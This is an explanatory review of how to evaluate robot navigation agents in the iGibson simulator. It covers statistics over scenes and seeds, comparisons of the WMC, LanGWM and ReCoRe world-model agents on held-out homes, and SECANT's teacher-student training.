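The PointGoal result depends heavily on when training stops. At 400,000 steps, randomisation added only 2 points on average, and the randomised agent did worse in two of the four scenes. Stopping there would have suggested that randomisation hardly matters for a depth agent. Over the next 400,000 steps, the randomised agent's average rose by almost 15 points. The average of the agent without randomisation rose by about 3 points, entirely because of Rs_int, while its average in the other three homes stayed at about 23%.

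Longer training can also shrink an advantage. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained object navigation agents in simulated houses and then changed how those houses looked. Shifting the colours of the camera image during training helped one agent after 150,000 steps, but much of that benefit had disappeared after 300,000.

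*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends fixing the budget in steps instead of episodes, because an agent that wanders takes more steps per episode and so would get more practice from the same number of episodes. It also suggests plotting the score against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test measures early learning rather than the level the agent can eventually reach. Both of Shen and colleagues' randomised agents were still improving between the two reported points, so the final gain could be larger or smaller than the published one.

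Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lowering one setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had previously outscored them.

### Scores in the training scenes

A held-out success rate of 31% could come from an agent that reached 90% of its goals in the training scenes, or from one that reached only 35% there and never learned the task well. The first agent probably needs more varied training, while the second needs longer training or a better learning method.

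Shen and colleagues give no training-scene scores for these two experiments, so either explanation could be right. Their LiDAR agent succeeded in only 33% of simulated episodes in the very scene it had trained in, so an agent can score low in this simulator even in familiar surroundings. However, that agent used a different sensor and had no waypoints, so its result is weak evidence about the depth agent. Without training-scene scores, it is also unclear whether randomisation narrowed the gap between familiar and new homes or made the agent better in both.

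Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 copies of DreamerV3, a world-model agent, with five seeds in each of five houses. Five of the copies succeeded in fewer than half of the test episodes in their own training house. The researchers kept these runs in the raw success rates but excluded them when measuring how much a change of appearance reduced performance. This is sensible because an agent that fails nearly everywhere has little performance to lose, so including it makes the average drop look smaller.

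The training-scene test should differ from the held-out test only in the scenes and textures. It needs start positions the agent did not train on and routes of similar length. Srivastava and colleagues kept 20% of the reachable floor positions in each house out of training and drew 25 test starts from them. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for flying robots, reports both scores. To measure the effect of more training scenes, it tested three training seeds on 100 fixed episodes in each of five familiar and five new scenes.

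An average over scenes can hide a home where the agent fails badly. When Srivastava and colleagues repainted the walls, floors and ceilings, their agents' average success rate fell from 96% to 87% in one house but from 90% to 32% in another. In Shen and colleagues' PointGoal test, the gain from randomisation at 800,000 steps ranged from 8 points in Merom_0_int to 23 in Beechwood_0_int.

### Choosing a checkpoint and freezing the policy

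Choosing checkpoints by their test scores inflates those scores by varying amounts. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for ship navigation, measured an average increase of only 0.13 percentage points in its main score, and never more than 0.32. Its test covered 92 days of data, so luck could have little effect on the score, but it can have more in a test with only three or four homes.

Other fields have seen much larger effects. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a well-known case from image recognition in which most of the reported gains from new methods disappeared once researchers stopped using the test data to make choices.

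Validating on data from the training scenes avoids this bias but can miss good checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared checkpoints chosen on familiar data with the best ones for the new data. Choosing on familiar data captured only about 53% of the possible improvement in one setting and 26% in another. The true shortfall is smaller, because the best score on the new data is partly luck. Still, this is a good reason to validate in separate homes, where the agent faces the same kind of novelty as in the test.

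The choice of rule can change which method scores higher. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared a method called IRM with ordinary training on wildlife photographs from one location. IRM scored 52.2% and ordinary training 50.8% when the validation data came from the training locations. When the validation data came from a location left out of training, IRM scored 44.2% and ordinary training 47.5%. These differences are small relative to their margins of error, but papers often rank methods by differences of this size.

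If no validation homes are available, the tester can report the last checkpoint. Shen and colleagues report scores at round step counts, which suggests they did not search for the best checkpoint. Patterson and colleagues advise training agents again with the chosen settings and new seeds, and reporting only those runs, because the settings may have scored well on the tuning seeds by luck.

Freezing the policy means switching off learning and no longer updating any running averages used to rescale the inputs. Any memory in the network must also start empty in each episode unless the test allows otherwise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends reporting results with test-time adaptation separately from results without it.

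The tester should also say whether the policy samples its actions at random or always takes the one it rates highest. A policy that samples can score differently from one test to the next, even with the same weights. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two types of small agent in a grid world, with 30 seeds of each, and tested the trained agents repeatedly on the same maps. Across seeds, the scores from two such tests correlated at only 0.81 for one type of agent and 0.70 for the other.

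### The list of start and goal positions

iGibson's random PointGoal task draws a new start and goal at every reset, according to Stanford's documentation. If two agents each run 100 such episodes, one of them may get easier routes. The tester should therefore draw the pairs once, check that each goal is reachable, store the shortest distance, and use the same list for every agent. The furniture must also return to its original position after each episode, since a robot that has pushed a chair aside makes the next episode easier or harder.

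A shared list of episodes also allows a more sensitive comparison. Episodes in which both agents succeed, or both fail, do not show which has the higher success rate, so McNemar's test uses only the episodes that exactly one agent completes. *Physical AI* calculates that an unpaired comparison needs about 356 independent episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

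Shen and colleagues do not state how many episodes they ran. Their scores for single scenes are all whole percentages, which would be consistent with 100 episodes per scene. If so, each score in the tables has a 95% margin of error of about 7 to 10 points, and the 8-point gain in Merom_0_int could easily be due to chance.

### Uncertainty from having only four test scenes

What matters to most readers is how much randomisation would help in homes in general. The four test scenes are a small sample of those homes, so the calculation should treat each scene as one observation. At 800,000 steps, the PointGoal gains were 11, 23, 8 and 12 points. Their mean is 13.5 and their standard deviation s is 6.56. With n = 4 scenes, the multiplier t from Student's t-distribution, which allows for estimating the spread from so few values, is 3.18. The 95% interval is

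$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 13.5 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{6.56}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 13.5 \pm 10.4$$

or about 3 to 24 points. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Experiment | Gains in the four scenes (points) | Mean gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 400,000 steps | −6, 5, 11, −2 | 2 | −10 to 14 |
| PointGoal, 800,000 steps | 11, 23, 8, 12 | 13.5 | 3 to 24 |
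| Lamp, 100,000 steps | −3, 11, 5, 6 | 4.75 | −4 to 14 |
| Lamp, 200,000 steps | 5, 8, 16, 2 | 7.75 | −2 to 17 |

Randomisation had probably helped the depth agent by step 800,000, though the benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. The lamp result also suggests a benefit, but the data are compatible with none.

Even the PointGoal interval relies on the assumption that gains in different homes roughly follow a bell curve, and four values are too few to confirm this. A sign test avoids the assumption. If randomisation made no difference, each gain would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all four would have the same sign 2 times in 16, or 12.5% of the time. No result from four scenes can therefore reach the 5% level on this test. Six scenes could, because the chance of all six signs matching is 2 in 64, or about 3%.

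The bootstrap, a common alternative, works badly with so few scenes. It draws four gains at random from the observed four, allowing repeats, and records their mean. After many draws, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. For the PointGoal gains, this interval is about 9 to 20 points, half the width of the t interval, because the bootstrap cannot account for homes unlike the four tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which recommends the bootstrap for results over many tasks, also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with only three training runs.

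### More episodes, more scenes or more seeds

The uncertainty has several sources, and each calls for a different remedy. Reveron-Fonseca separates them with a formula that applies to homes as well as to grid-world maps. If the tester trains k seeds of each agent and runs m episodes in each of n homes, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{home}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{home}}}{k\,n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{k\,n\,m}$$

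The four terms represent seeds that are better or worse in every home, homes in which the method helps more or less, seeds that happen to suit particular homes, and chance in single episodes. Increasing m shrinks only the last term. If the true gain varies between homes with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval would be about ±8 points with four homes and about ±4 with eight, even with unlimited episodes.

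More episodes could still have made Shen and colleagues' result more precise. If they ran 100 independent episodes per scene, chance alone would give the four PointGoal gains a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, which almost exactly matches the spread in the table. The true gain may therefore be similar in all four homes, but four values are far too few to establish this. Running more episodes in the same homes also would not measure the gain in a fifth home.

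A tester with a fixed number of episodes should generally spread them over more homes. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in many artificial worlds, compared one episode in each of 80 worlds with three episodes in each of 27. The total number of episodes was about the same, but repeating episodes gave estimates with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance. Two floors of one house should not count as independent homes, since a method that helps on one floor may well help on the other for the same reason.

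Training agents with more random seeds does not remove the need to test in more homes. Reveron-Fonseca used 64 test maps, and for the simpler of the two agents, the differences between maps alone gave a margin of about ±7 points for any claim about new maps. Training more agents could not have reduced that margin to ±5.

Variation between seeds needs a separate check because the interval over scenes may not reflect it at all. A lucky seed may produce an agent that does better in every home, which raises all four gains together and shifts the interval upwards without widening it. Shen and colleagues do not say how many seeds they trained. If they trained only one per condition, some of the 13.5 points may be due to a lucky seed, and the interval of 3 to 24 points does not account for that.

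Such luck can affect scores substantially. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of more than 8 points for both types of agent, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Reliably detecting a true gap of 20 points would then take three seeds per method, a gap of 13.5 points about six seeds, a gap of 10 points 11 seeds, and a gap of 5 points 43 seeds. These figures are only a rough guide for iGibson because they come from small networks on one simple task, but nobody appears to have published the equivalent measurement for iGibson itself.

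General advice on the number of seeds varies widely. In *CRAX*, the 95% margin shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and little further after that. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few if a small share of runs fail badly. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs failed, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including no failures. A sample without failures made the method look better and more reliable than it was. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, calls for at least 100 seeds per method and environment.

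*CRAX* and *Position* disagree partly because they measure different things. *CRAX* reports how wide the intervals are, while *Position* checked how often bootstrap intervals contain the true value and found that they often miss it when there are few seeds. A narrow interval can still miss the true value, and on two tasks in *CRAX* the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

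Most iGibson projects cannot run a hundred seeds. Poudel and colleagues reported three days per run, so running two methods with ten seeds each would occupy a workstation for 60 days. A realistic compromise is to run five to ten seeds per method and report each seed's score, so that readers can see any failed runs. The tester can then give one interval over seeds and another over homes.

Some papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging. It makes results from few runs more stable, but Patterson and colleagues warn that it can hide important failures. With four test homes, it would discard the home where the agent did worst.

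## Agents trained in five buildings and tested in two others

Researchers at Toshiba's laboratory in Cambridge and Roberto Cipolla of the University of Cambridge have tested three successive agents on the same iGibson split. They train each agent in five buildings and test it in two others, Ihlen and Rs, with held-out textures. Because the split is the same, the scores can be compared across all three agents, which is an unusually long series for colour-camera agents in unseen homes.

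Their first agent, WMC (World Model with invariant Causal features), dates from 2022. LanGWM (Language Grounded World Model) and ReCoRe (Regularized Contrastive Representation learning) followed in 2023. According to Toshiba's *World Models for Embodied Agents*, WMC appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and ReCoRe at CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference. LanGWM is a preprint.

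All three build on DreamerV2, a world-model agent that compresses each camera image into a short numerical code and learns to rebuild the image from it. The code for a hallway must record the pattern of the carpet as well as the positions of the walls, so a policy trained on it can come to rely on the carpet. In the held-out homes, DreamerV2 reached only 1.5% of its goals after 500,000 training steps. Poudel and colleagues therefore looked for a code that records the shape of a room but not its decoration.

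### How ReCoRe learns

ReCoRe scores highest of the three agents, and WMC has almost the same design. Training starts with a colour image of 120 by 160 pixels from the robot's camera. The software makes two altered views of this image by shifting it by up to 10 pixels, changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, blurring it, sometimes removing the colour, and blanking out a patch. Poudel and colleagues left out resizing because enlarging the picture would make a chair look closer than it is.

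An encoder, here a network with five convolutional layers, turns each view into a code. The contrastive loss then rewards the encoder for giving the two views of one image similar codes, and for giving different images different codes. Poudel and colleagues use a version called InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}^{q} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

Here q is the code of one view of an image, k₊ is the code of the other view of the same image, and each kᵢ is the code of a view of a different image. W is a learned matrix, and the product of q, W and k is a single number that measures how well q and k match.

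The loss works like a multiple-choice question in which the encoder must pick the second view of the same image. With the published batch size of 50 images, there are 100 options. If all of them match equally well, the fraction is 1/100 and the loss is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the right option scores 5 higher than each of the other 99, the fraction rises to about 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. Because the two views differ in colour and sharpness, the encoder does best by ignoring both.

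A second copy of the encoder computes the codes k. Its weights slowly follow those of the first copy, which makes training more stable. WMC also used only every fifth frame of an episode, because a slow robot sees nearly the same view in consecutive frames and the loss would otherwise push apart codes that should be similar.

The code goes into a recurrent world model, which keeps a memory of the episode:

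$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})$$

The memory h at step t depends on the previous memory, the previous state s and the previous action a. The model estimates the new state twice, once from the memory and the current image, and once from the memory alone. The KL divergence measures how much the two estimates differ. As training reduces this difference, the model gets better at predicting the next state without a camera image.

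The model also has to predict the reward and the depth image from the state and the memory. The depth target distinguishes WMC and ReCoRe from DreamerV2, which predicts the colour image instead. Textures do not affect depth, so the correct depth image is the same whatever colours the encoder received. The simulator supplies the true depth image during training, and the robot does not need it afterwards.

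The world model and the encoder train together on the sum of the four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\mathcal{L}^{q}_t + \mathcal{L}^{d}_t + \mathcal{L}^{r}_t + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{KL}_t\right)\right]$$

The terms are the contrastive loss, the errors in predicted depth (d) and predicted reward (r), and the KL divergence. The weight β is 1 in the published settings.

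The policy trains separately, on sequences that the world model predicts, so it also learns from any mistakes in those predictions. Starting from a state in the recorded data, one network (the actor) chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. A second network (the critic) estimates the reward beyond those steps. The actor gradually shifts towards actions with higher predicted total reward.

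### Why the contrastive loss fails without a depth target

Removing depth prediction from ReCoRe cut its success rate at 500,000 steps from 59.7% to 0.8%. CURL, an older model-free agent, uses the same kind of contrastive loss and reached 31.4% without any depth target, so the contrastive loss itself did not cause the drop.

Poudel and colleagues attribute the failure to training the encoder separately from the policy. In CURL, the two learn together from rewards. If the encoder's output leaves out the distance to a wall, the agent's estimates of future reward are wrong, and correcting them also updates the encoder. In a Dreamer-type agent, the encoder learns only from the world model's losses, so the policy's mistakes don't change it.

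Without the depth target, the model can reduce those losses while learning little about the room. Its encoder can match two views of a kitchen by the outline of a lampshade, without encoding how far away anything is. Predicting the reward probably doesn't require much more, because most of the reward is for progress towards the goal, and the model receives the positions of the robot and the goal directly. The KL term may even make this worse, since a state that contains almost no information is easy to predict.

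The group calls this feature collapse, meaning that the codes become nearly the same for every image. Their evidence is the success rate, which cannot show where the information is lost. If all the encoder's codes were identical, the contrastive loss would stay near 4.6, so training discourages complete collapse in the encoder. The codes may remain distinct but be useless for driving, or the information may be lost between the encoder and the state. To tell these apart, one could freeze the network and train a small extra network to predict depth, first from the codes and then from the states.

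Training the model to reconstruct the colour image instead of the depth image gave a success rate of only 19.2%. Reconstructing the colour image does force the code to describe the room. But unlike reconstructing depth, it conflicts with the contrastive loss, which pushes the encoder to discard the colours that the reconstruction requires.

Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that other Dreamer-type agents that do not reconstruct their input had also consistently underperformed on challenging benchmarks. It introduces Dreamer-CDP to address this without image reconstruction. ReCoRe's 0.8% is therefore evidence against one combination of losses, and other designs may work without a depth target.

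### WMC's replay with new textures

One component of WMC, which Poudel and colleagues call action replay with texture randomisation, is not in the description of ReCoRe. The simulator repeats a recorded drive with changed textures, producing two images of the same spot with different surfaces. This gives the contrastive loss better pairs than altering images can, because the simulator can replace a wooden floor with tiles, while shifting a picture's colours can only tint it.

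WMC reached 47.3% at 500,000 steps with the replay and 27.8% without it. The scores by scene show where the difference arose:

| Agent at 500,000 steps | Ihlen_0_int | Ihlen_1_int | Rs_int | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 58.6% | 15.7% | 67.4% | 47.3% |
| WMC without replay | 45.1% | 11.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% |
| DreamerV2 with depth target and augmentation | 38.0% | 9.0% | 52.7% | 33.2% |

About 70% of the total drop came from Rs_int. The agent in the last row, which has no contrastive loss, averages more than 5 points higher than WMC without replay. However, WMC without replay did better on both floors of Ihlen and led on average at 100,000 steps, 13.1% to 7.0%. The contrastive loss seems to have sped up early learning, but its benefit at 500,000 steps depended on the replay. Poudel and colleagues suggest that the additional constraint makes the training problem harder.

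The group acknowledges that nobody can change all the surfaces of a real house between two identical drives, which limits what WMC can offer a robot that learns in a real home. In a simulator, repeating a drive with different surfaces requires only extra rendering and driving.

The same experiments show that the depth target and data augmentation each help more when combined with the other. DreamerV2 succeeded in 1.5% of episodes as published, 2.7% with the depth target alone, 13.0% with augmentation alone, and 33.2% with both. This is likely because, without augmentation, the network can learn to infer depth from textures specific to the training homes, which fails on new ones. Augmentation makes those cues less reliable, so the network has to find others.

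The WMC paper's table gives DreamerV2 with augmentation an average of 13.0%, but the three scene scores it lists, 7.2%, 1.1% and 9.7%, average 6.0%. The later ReCoRe paper lists 14.7%, 3.9% and 20.5%, which do average 13.0%, so its scores are the ones to use.

### LanGWM's masked objects and text prompts

In *LanGWM* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023), the group tried to improve the encoder with language. Their starting idea was that words sort things by meaning. A chair is called a chair whatever its upholstery, so an encoder that links image regions to words might depend less on texture.

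During training, the software hides up to three objects in the camera image, each behind a rectangle, and stops early if the rectangles cover 75% of the image. For each hidden object, it fills in a sentence template with the kind of object, its direction and its distance, for example that there is a table far away on the left. BERT, a frozen language model with 110 million parameters, turns each sentence into a series of vectors.

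A transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of its input to any other, then processes the image and text codes together. Next, the software discards the text codes, so the model has to predict the depth image, including the hidden regions, and the reward from the image codes alone. Information about the hidden table can therefore help only if the transformer has already moved it from the text into the image codes. At test time, the agent gets an empty description and doesn't need BERT.

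The agent reached 6.8% of its goals after 100,000 steps, and the paper gives no score for 500,000 steps. Poudel and colleagues present this as the best result at 100,000 steps, apart from an agent that uses a large pretrained image network. But WMC had reached 22.3% on the same split a year earlier. The group cited the WMC paper as the source of the split but left WMC's score out of the comparison table.

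The text seems to help within LanGWM's architecture. The success rate was 1.5% with masked objects and empty descriptions, and 1.7% with neither masks nor descriptions. The group concludes that both the masks and the text are necessary, but they did not test descriptions without masks, so the need for masks is less certain.

LanGWM compares less favourably with a simpler agent. Besides language, it uses a depth target and data augmentation. DreamerV2 with just those two additions and no language reached 7.0% at 100,000 steps in the WMC experiments. The text therefore raised a weak transformer-based agent to about the level of a simpler one. LanGWM might still gain more from longer training, but the paper does not report any.

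### The scores in the held-out homes

For ReCoRe, Poudel and colleagues used the contrastive loss again and compared the agent with several others. RAD is a model-free agent that trains on altered images. Masked World Models (MWM) hides parts of the image and learns to fill them in. The strongest competitor combines DreamerV2 with the frozen encoder of Grounding DINO, a large network pretrained to find objects in images from a text description.

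The table adds WMC and LanGWM from their own papers. All scores are averages over the three held-out scenes and three training runs:

| Agent | Success rate, 100,000 steps | Success rate, 500,000 steps | SPL, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.01 |
| MWM | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| DreamerV2 with augmentation | 5.5% | 13.0% | 0.08 |
| CURL | 4.7% | 31.4% | 0.28 |
| RAD | 0.5% | 36.3% | 0.33 |
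| WMC | 22.3% | 47.3% | 0.36 |
| DreamerV2 on frozen Grounding DINO | 37.1% | 50.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCoRe | 36.0% | 59.7% | 0.50 |
| LanGWM | 6.8% | – | – |

The ranking depends on how long the agents train. RAD had the lowest score in the table at 100,000 steps but had overtaken CURL by 500,000. ReCoRe and the Grounding DINO agent were about level at 100,000 steps, and ReCoRe was 9.7 points ahead at 500,000. A large pretrained encoder gives an agent a fast start because it has already learned to recognise furniture. ReCoRe's encoder is trained from scratch but can keep adapting to the task.

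The Grounding DINO result is also good evidence that DreamerV2's main weakness is its encoder. Replacing the encoder's features with frozen ones raised the success rate from 1.5% to 50.0%, while the world model and policy were still trained from scratch with DreamerV2's method.

ReCoRe's lead is smaller in SPL, 0.50 against 0.45. The average efficiency of successful episodes was about 0.84 for ReCoRe and 0.90 for the Grounding DINO agent. ReCoRe may drive less directly, or it may complete some hard episodes that the other agent fails, which would lower its average efficiency without a loss of skill. Comparing efficiency only on episodes that both agents complete would show which explanation is right.

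ReCoRe takes about twice as long to train as DreamerV2. Once deployed, its small five-layer encoder needs much less computing power than Grounding DINO, a large pretrained network. This matters for a cheap robot with no fast graphics card.

### One hard floor in Ihlen

The average of 59.7% hides a wide spread:

| Agent at 500,000 steps | Ihlen_0_int | Ihlen_1_int | Rs_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | 40.8% | 11.4% | 41.9% |
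| RAD | 48.8% | 11.6% | 48.5% |
| DreamerV2 on frozen Grounding DINO | 60.9% | 23.2% | 65.8% |
| ReCoRe | 75.3% | 26.5% | 77.3% |

ReCoRe succeeded in about three quarters of episodes in two of the homes but in about one quarter in Ihlen_1_int, where it led the Grounding DINO agent by only 3.3 points in success rate and 0.01 in SPL.

The test changes layout and textures together, so either could cause a poor result. But ReCoRe's success rates on the two Ihlen floors differ by almost 49 percentage points, even though the textures on both floors come from the same held-out list. New textures alone are therefore unlikely to explain the poor result upstairs. Narrow passages, more crowded rooms or longer routes are more plausible causes. A tester could start by comparing the lengths of the shortest routes on the two floors.

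The small number of homes also makes the comparison between the top two agents uncertain. ReCoRe's leads over the Grounding DINO agent were 14.4, 3.3 and 11.5 points. If each scene counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average lead is about −5 to 24 points. The same calculation gives an interval of about 5 to 42 points for ReCoRe's lead over RAD. ReCoRe is very likely better than RAD in homes like these, but its advantage over the Grounding DINO agent could be due to the choice of homes.

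Even those intervals are probably too narrow, since two of the three scenes are floors of one house, Ihlen. Ihlen also counts twice in the average, and giving the two buildings equal weight would raise ReCoRe's score from 59.7% to 64.1%.

Three training runs per agent are also few for judging a difference of 10 points. The group's navigation tables give only averages over the three runs, so readers cannot check whether one unusually good run raised an average. The gap between ReCoRe and DreamerV2 is much larger, so the small number of runs does not put it in doubt.

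### Two sets of ablations

An ablation is a test in which researchers remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. The WMC and ReCoRe papers contain ablations that appear to match, judging by their descriptions:

| Training losses and data, 500,000 steps | WMC paper | ReCoRe paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| Depth target and augmentation, no contrastive loss | 33.2% | 22.1% |
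| Depth target only | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Contrastive loss with colour-image target | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| Contrastive loss with no image or depth target | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The effect of the contrastive loss differs between the two papers. In the ReCoRe experiments, adding it to an agent with a depth target and augmentation raised the score by 37.6 points. In the WMC experiments, adding it together with the replay raised the score by 14.1 points, while adding it without the replay lowered the score by 5.4 points. Neither paper explains why the agent without contrastive loss scored 33.2% in one and 22.1% in the other.

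The last two rows differ only by rounding. Their success rates at 500,000 steps are identical in all three scenes, so the group most likely reused the earlier runs. That is reasonable if nothing else changed, but the labels conflict. According to the WMC paper, the run with no target also had no texture replay, while the colour-image run isn't labelled as lacking it. If ReCoRe trained with the replay, the run with no target lacked two components instead of one. If ReCoRe trained without it, the colour-image run may have had an extra component.

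Despite this problem, the WMC paper still supports using a depth target. When neither run used replay, removing the depth target cut the success rate from 27.8% to 0.7%. The comparison between colour and depth targets is less certain, and so is how much the contrastive loss contributes.

It is also unclear why ReCoRe scored 12.4 points higher than WMC. Both papers describe the same losses and image alterations, and list identical network sizes, learning rates and other settings. An undocumented software change may be responsible, and with only three runs each, chance could account for part of the difference. A team that wants to reproduce the 59.7% result should therefore start from the group's code, if it can, and record whether texture replay is switched on.

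### Missing scores from the training homes

None of the three papers reports how often the agents reached their goals in the twelve training scenes, so DreamerV2's 1.5% could reflect either poor generalisation or a failure to learn navigation at all.

Poudel and colleagues favour the first explanation. They write in their conference slides that world models work "well on in-distribution tests" but generalise poorly. However, the in-distribution results they present come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. These results do not show that DreamerV2 learned to navigate in iGibson.

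Some indirect evidence supports their view. Most of the DreamerV3 agents that Srivastava and colleagues trained learned to find objects in their own training house, so this family of agents can learn navigation. Augmentation helped DreamerV2 a great deal, which would make sense if the agent had become too dependent on the look of the training homes. But augmentation can also help an agent learn the task in the first place, and DreamerV3 is a later version with a different training set-up.

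Anyone with the saved policies could settle this by running them in the training scenes, without further training. If DreamerV2 did badly there too, the comparison with ReCoRe would mostly measure how quickly each agent learns.

Training-scene scores would also help readers interpret ReCoRe's 26.5% in Ihlen_1_int. If ReCoRe does just as poorly on some training floors, that result may have little to do with the scene being new to it.

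### The need for depth during training

RAD, CURL and the Grounding DINO agent had no depth target, so ReCoRe had more information to learn from. Part of ReCoRe's lead may come from this extra information rather than from how it combines the losses. Giving the Grounding DINO agent a depth target too would make the comparison fairer.

A simulator supplies depth readings automatically, but a team that collects data with a real robot needs a depth camera, at least for training. For cases without depth, Poudel and colleagues suggest other targets, such as removing noise from the image or labelling each pixel with the kind of object it shows. They tried both in the DeepMind Control Suite, where ReCoRe had a higher average score than CURL in 8 of 12 comparisons with object labels and in 5 of 12 with noise removal. Those tests did not involve new surroundings. Object labels are also harder to obtain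 outside a simulator than depth readings.

Later work on real recordings suggests that the requirement is manageable. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026) trained a small world model on about 31,000 frames from farm robots with stereo cameras. The model learns to give a colour image a code similar to that of the matching depth image, rather than generating a depth image as ReCoRe does. After training, it needs only colour images.

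The error in estimating the robot's own motion from the codes fell by about a third. On recordings from a different robot and different environments, predictions 20 steps ahead also improved, with the similarity between predicted and actual final codes rising from 0.458 to 0.537. On the farm data, the ten-step predictions became slightly worse, dropping from 0.903 to 0.890. This is what one would expect if depth mainly helps with unfamiliar surroundings.

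Khan measured the quality of codes and predictions but did not train a driving policy, so the evidence about navigation is limited. The version with depth also had a larger prediction network during training, so depth may not account for all of the improvement.

*DAWN* (2026), a world model for four-legged robots, combines a contrastive loss with a depth target much as ReCoRe does. It is trained to produce a clean depth image from a noisy one, so the two losses serve to remove sensor noise instead of variation in texture.

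### Results since 2023

No agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on this split, so ReCoRe's 59.7% seems to remain the highest. That score is a poor guide to what current methods could achieve there, because research has largely moved to other simulators and nobody seems to have tested a newer pretrained encoder or DreamerV3 in these three homes.

The closest recent work in iGibson is by Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues, who used a different split and did not compare their agent with ReCoRe. Their method shares two ideas with the Toshiba work. It replays the same drives in environments with the same geometry but a different appearance, much as WMC's replay seems to do, and it uses a distance sensor, LiDAR, only while the encoder trains.

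The main difference is in how the contrastive loss treats pairs of different images. ReCoRe treats every other image in the batch as a negative example, even one that shows a corridor of the same shape in another home, so the loss pushes apart two encodings that should lead to the same action. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues compare the LiDAR readings of the two images and push their encodings apart less when the surroundings have a similar shape. They then freeze the encoder and train a model-free policy on top of it, so the encoder no longer has to learn alongside a world model.

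The paper on the LiDAR-guided loss also reports training-scene scores for every agent, which the Toshiba papers do not. Its own agent reached 83.8% of its goals in the training environment. Running both methods on the same split would show whether the LiDAR-guided loss is better than ReCoRe's depth target. The Toshiba split would be practical for this because its scenes and textures are fully listed.

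## Augmentation, teacher-student training and more training homes

ReCoRe raises held-out scores by training its encoder with extra losses. Other researchers have used simpler networks and changed how the agent trains, what moves in the training scenes, or how many homes it trains in.

### SECANT's expert and student

Training on heavily distorted images should teach an agent to ignore colours and textures, but it also makes reinforcement learning harder. While the agent is learning which actions earn rewards, it has only a rough estimate of future reward to guide it, and that estimate gets worse if the same corridor looks different at every step. Distortion is less of a problem for image classifiers because every training image has a correct label.

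Fan and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, a network called the expert learns the task by soft actor-critic from images with little alteration, usually just random cropping. It becomes good at the task but depends on the look of its training scene. In the second stage, the expert stays frozen while another network, the student, learns to copy it. The expert receives the original camera image o and the student receives a distorted version f(o). Training reduces the difference between their actions:

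$$\lVert \pi_s(f(o)) - \pi_e(o) \rVert$$

Suppose the expert turns left at 0.3 of full speed in a hallway. The student has to produce the same 0.3 when the image of that hallway has random colours, a bright patch over one corner or a faint photograph blended into it. This stage needs no rewards, because the expert supplies the target action for every image.

The first images come from the expert's drives, and later ones from the student's own. So if the student drifts too close to a wall, it learns what the expert would do there, even though the expert might never get that close on its own drives.

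Tests on other simulated tasks support training in two stages. When a robot arm had to open a door among new textures, the two-stage agent earned an average reward of 782, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning on strongly distorted images earned 47. Training both networks at the same time also worked worse on most tasks. For a simulated cheetah that had to run among random colours, it cut the reward from 582 to 302, probably because the student was copying an expert that kept changing.

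### Results on the iGibson lamp task

On the iGibson lamp task, Fan and colleagues ran five seeds per method and 20 episodes in each of the ten easy and ten hard test rooms. Unlike the Toshiba papers, theirs reports success in the training room too:

| Method | Training room | Easy rooms | Hard rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECANT | 64.0% | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| NetRand (images pass through a random filter) | 56.4% | 39.2% | 33.8% |
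| PAD (keeps adapting during the test) | 59.0% | 30.9% | 26.1% |
| Soft actor-critic with a side task | 54.2% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| Domain randomisation | 49.6% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Soft actor-critic, unaltered images | 68.7% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Soft actor-critic with random cropping | 51.0% | 12.9% | 7.9% |

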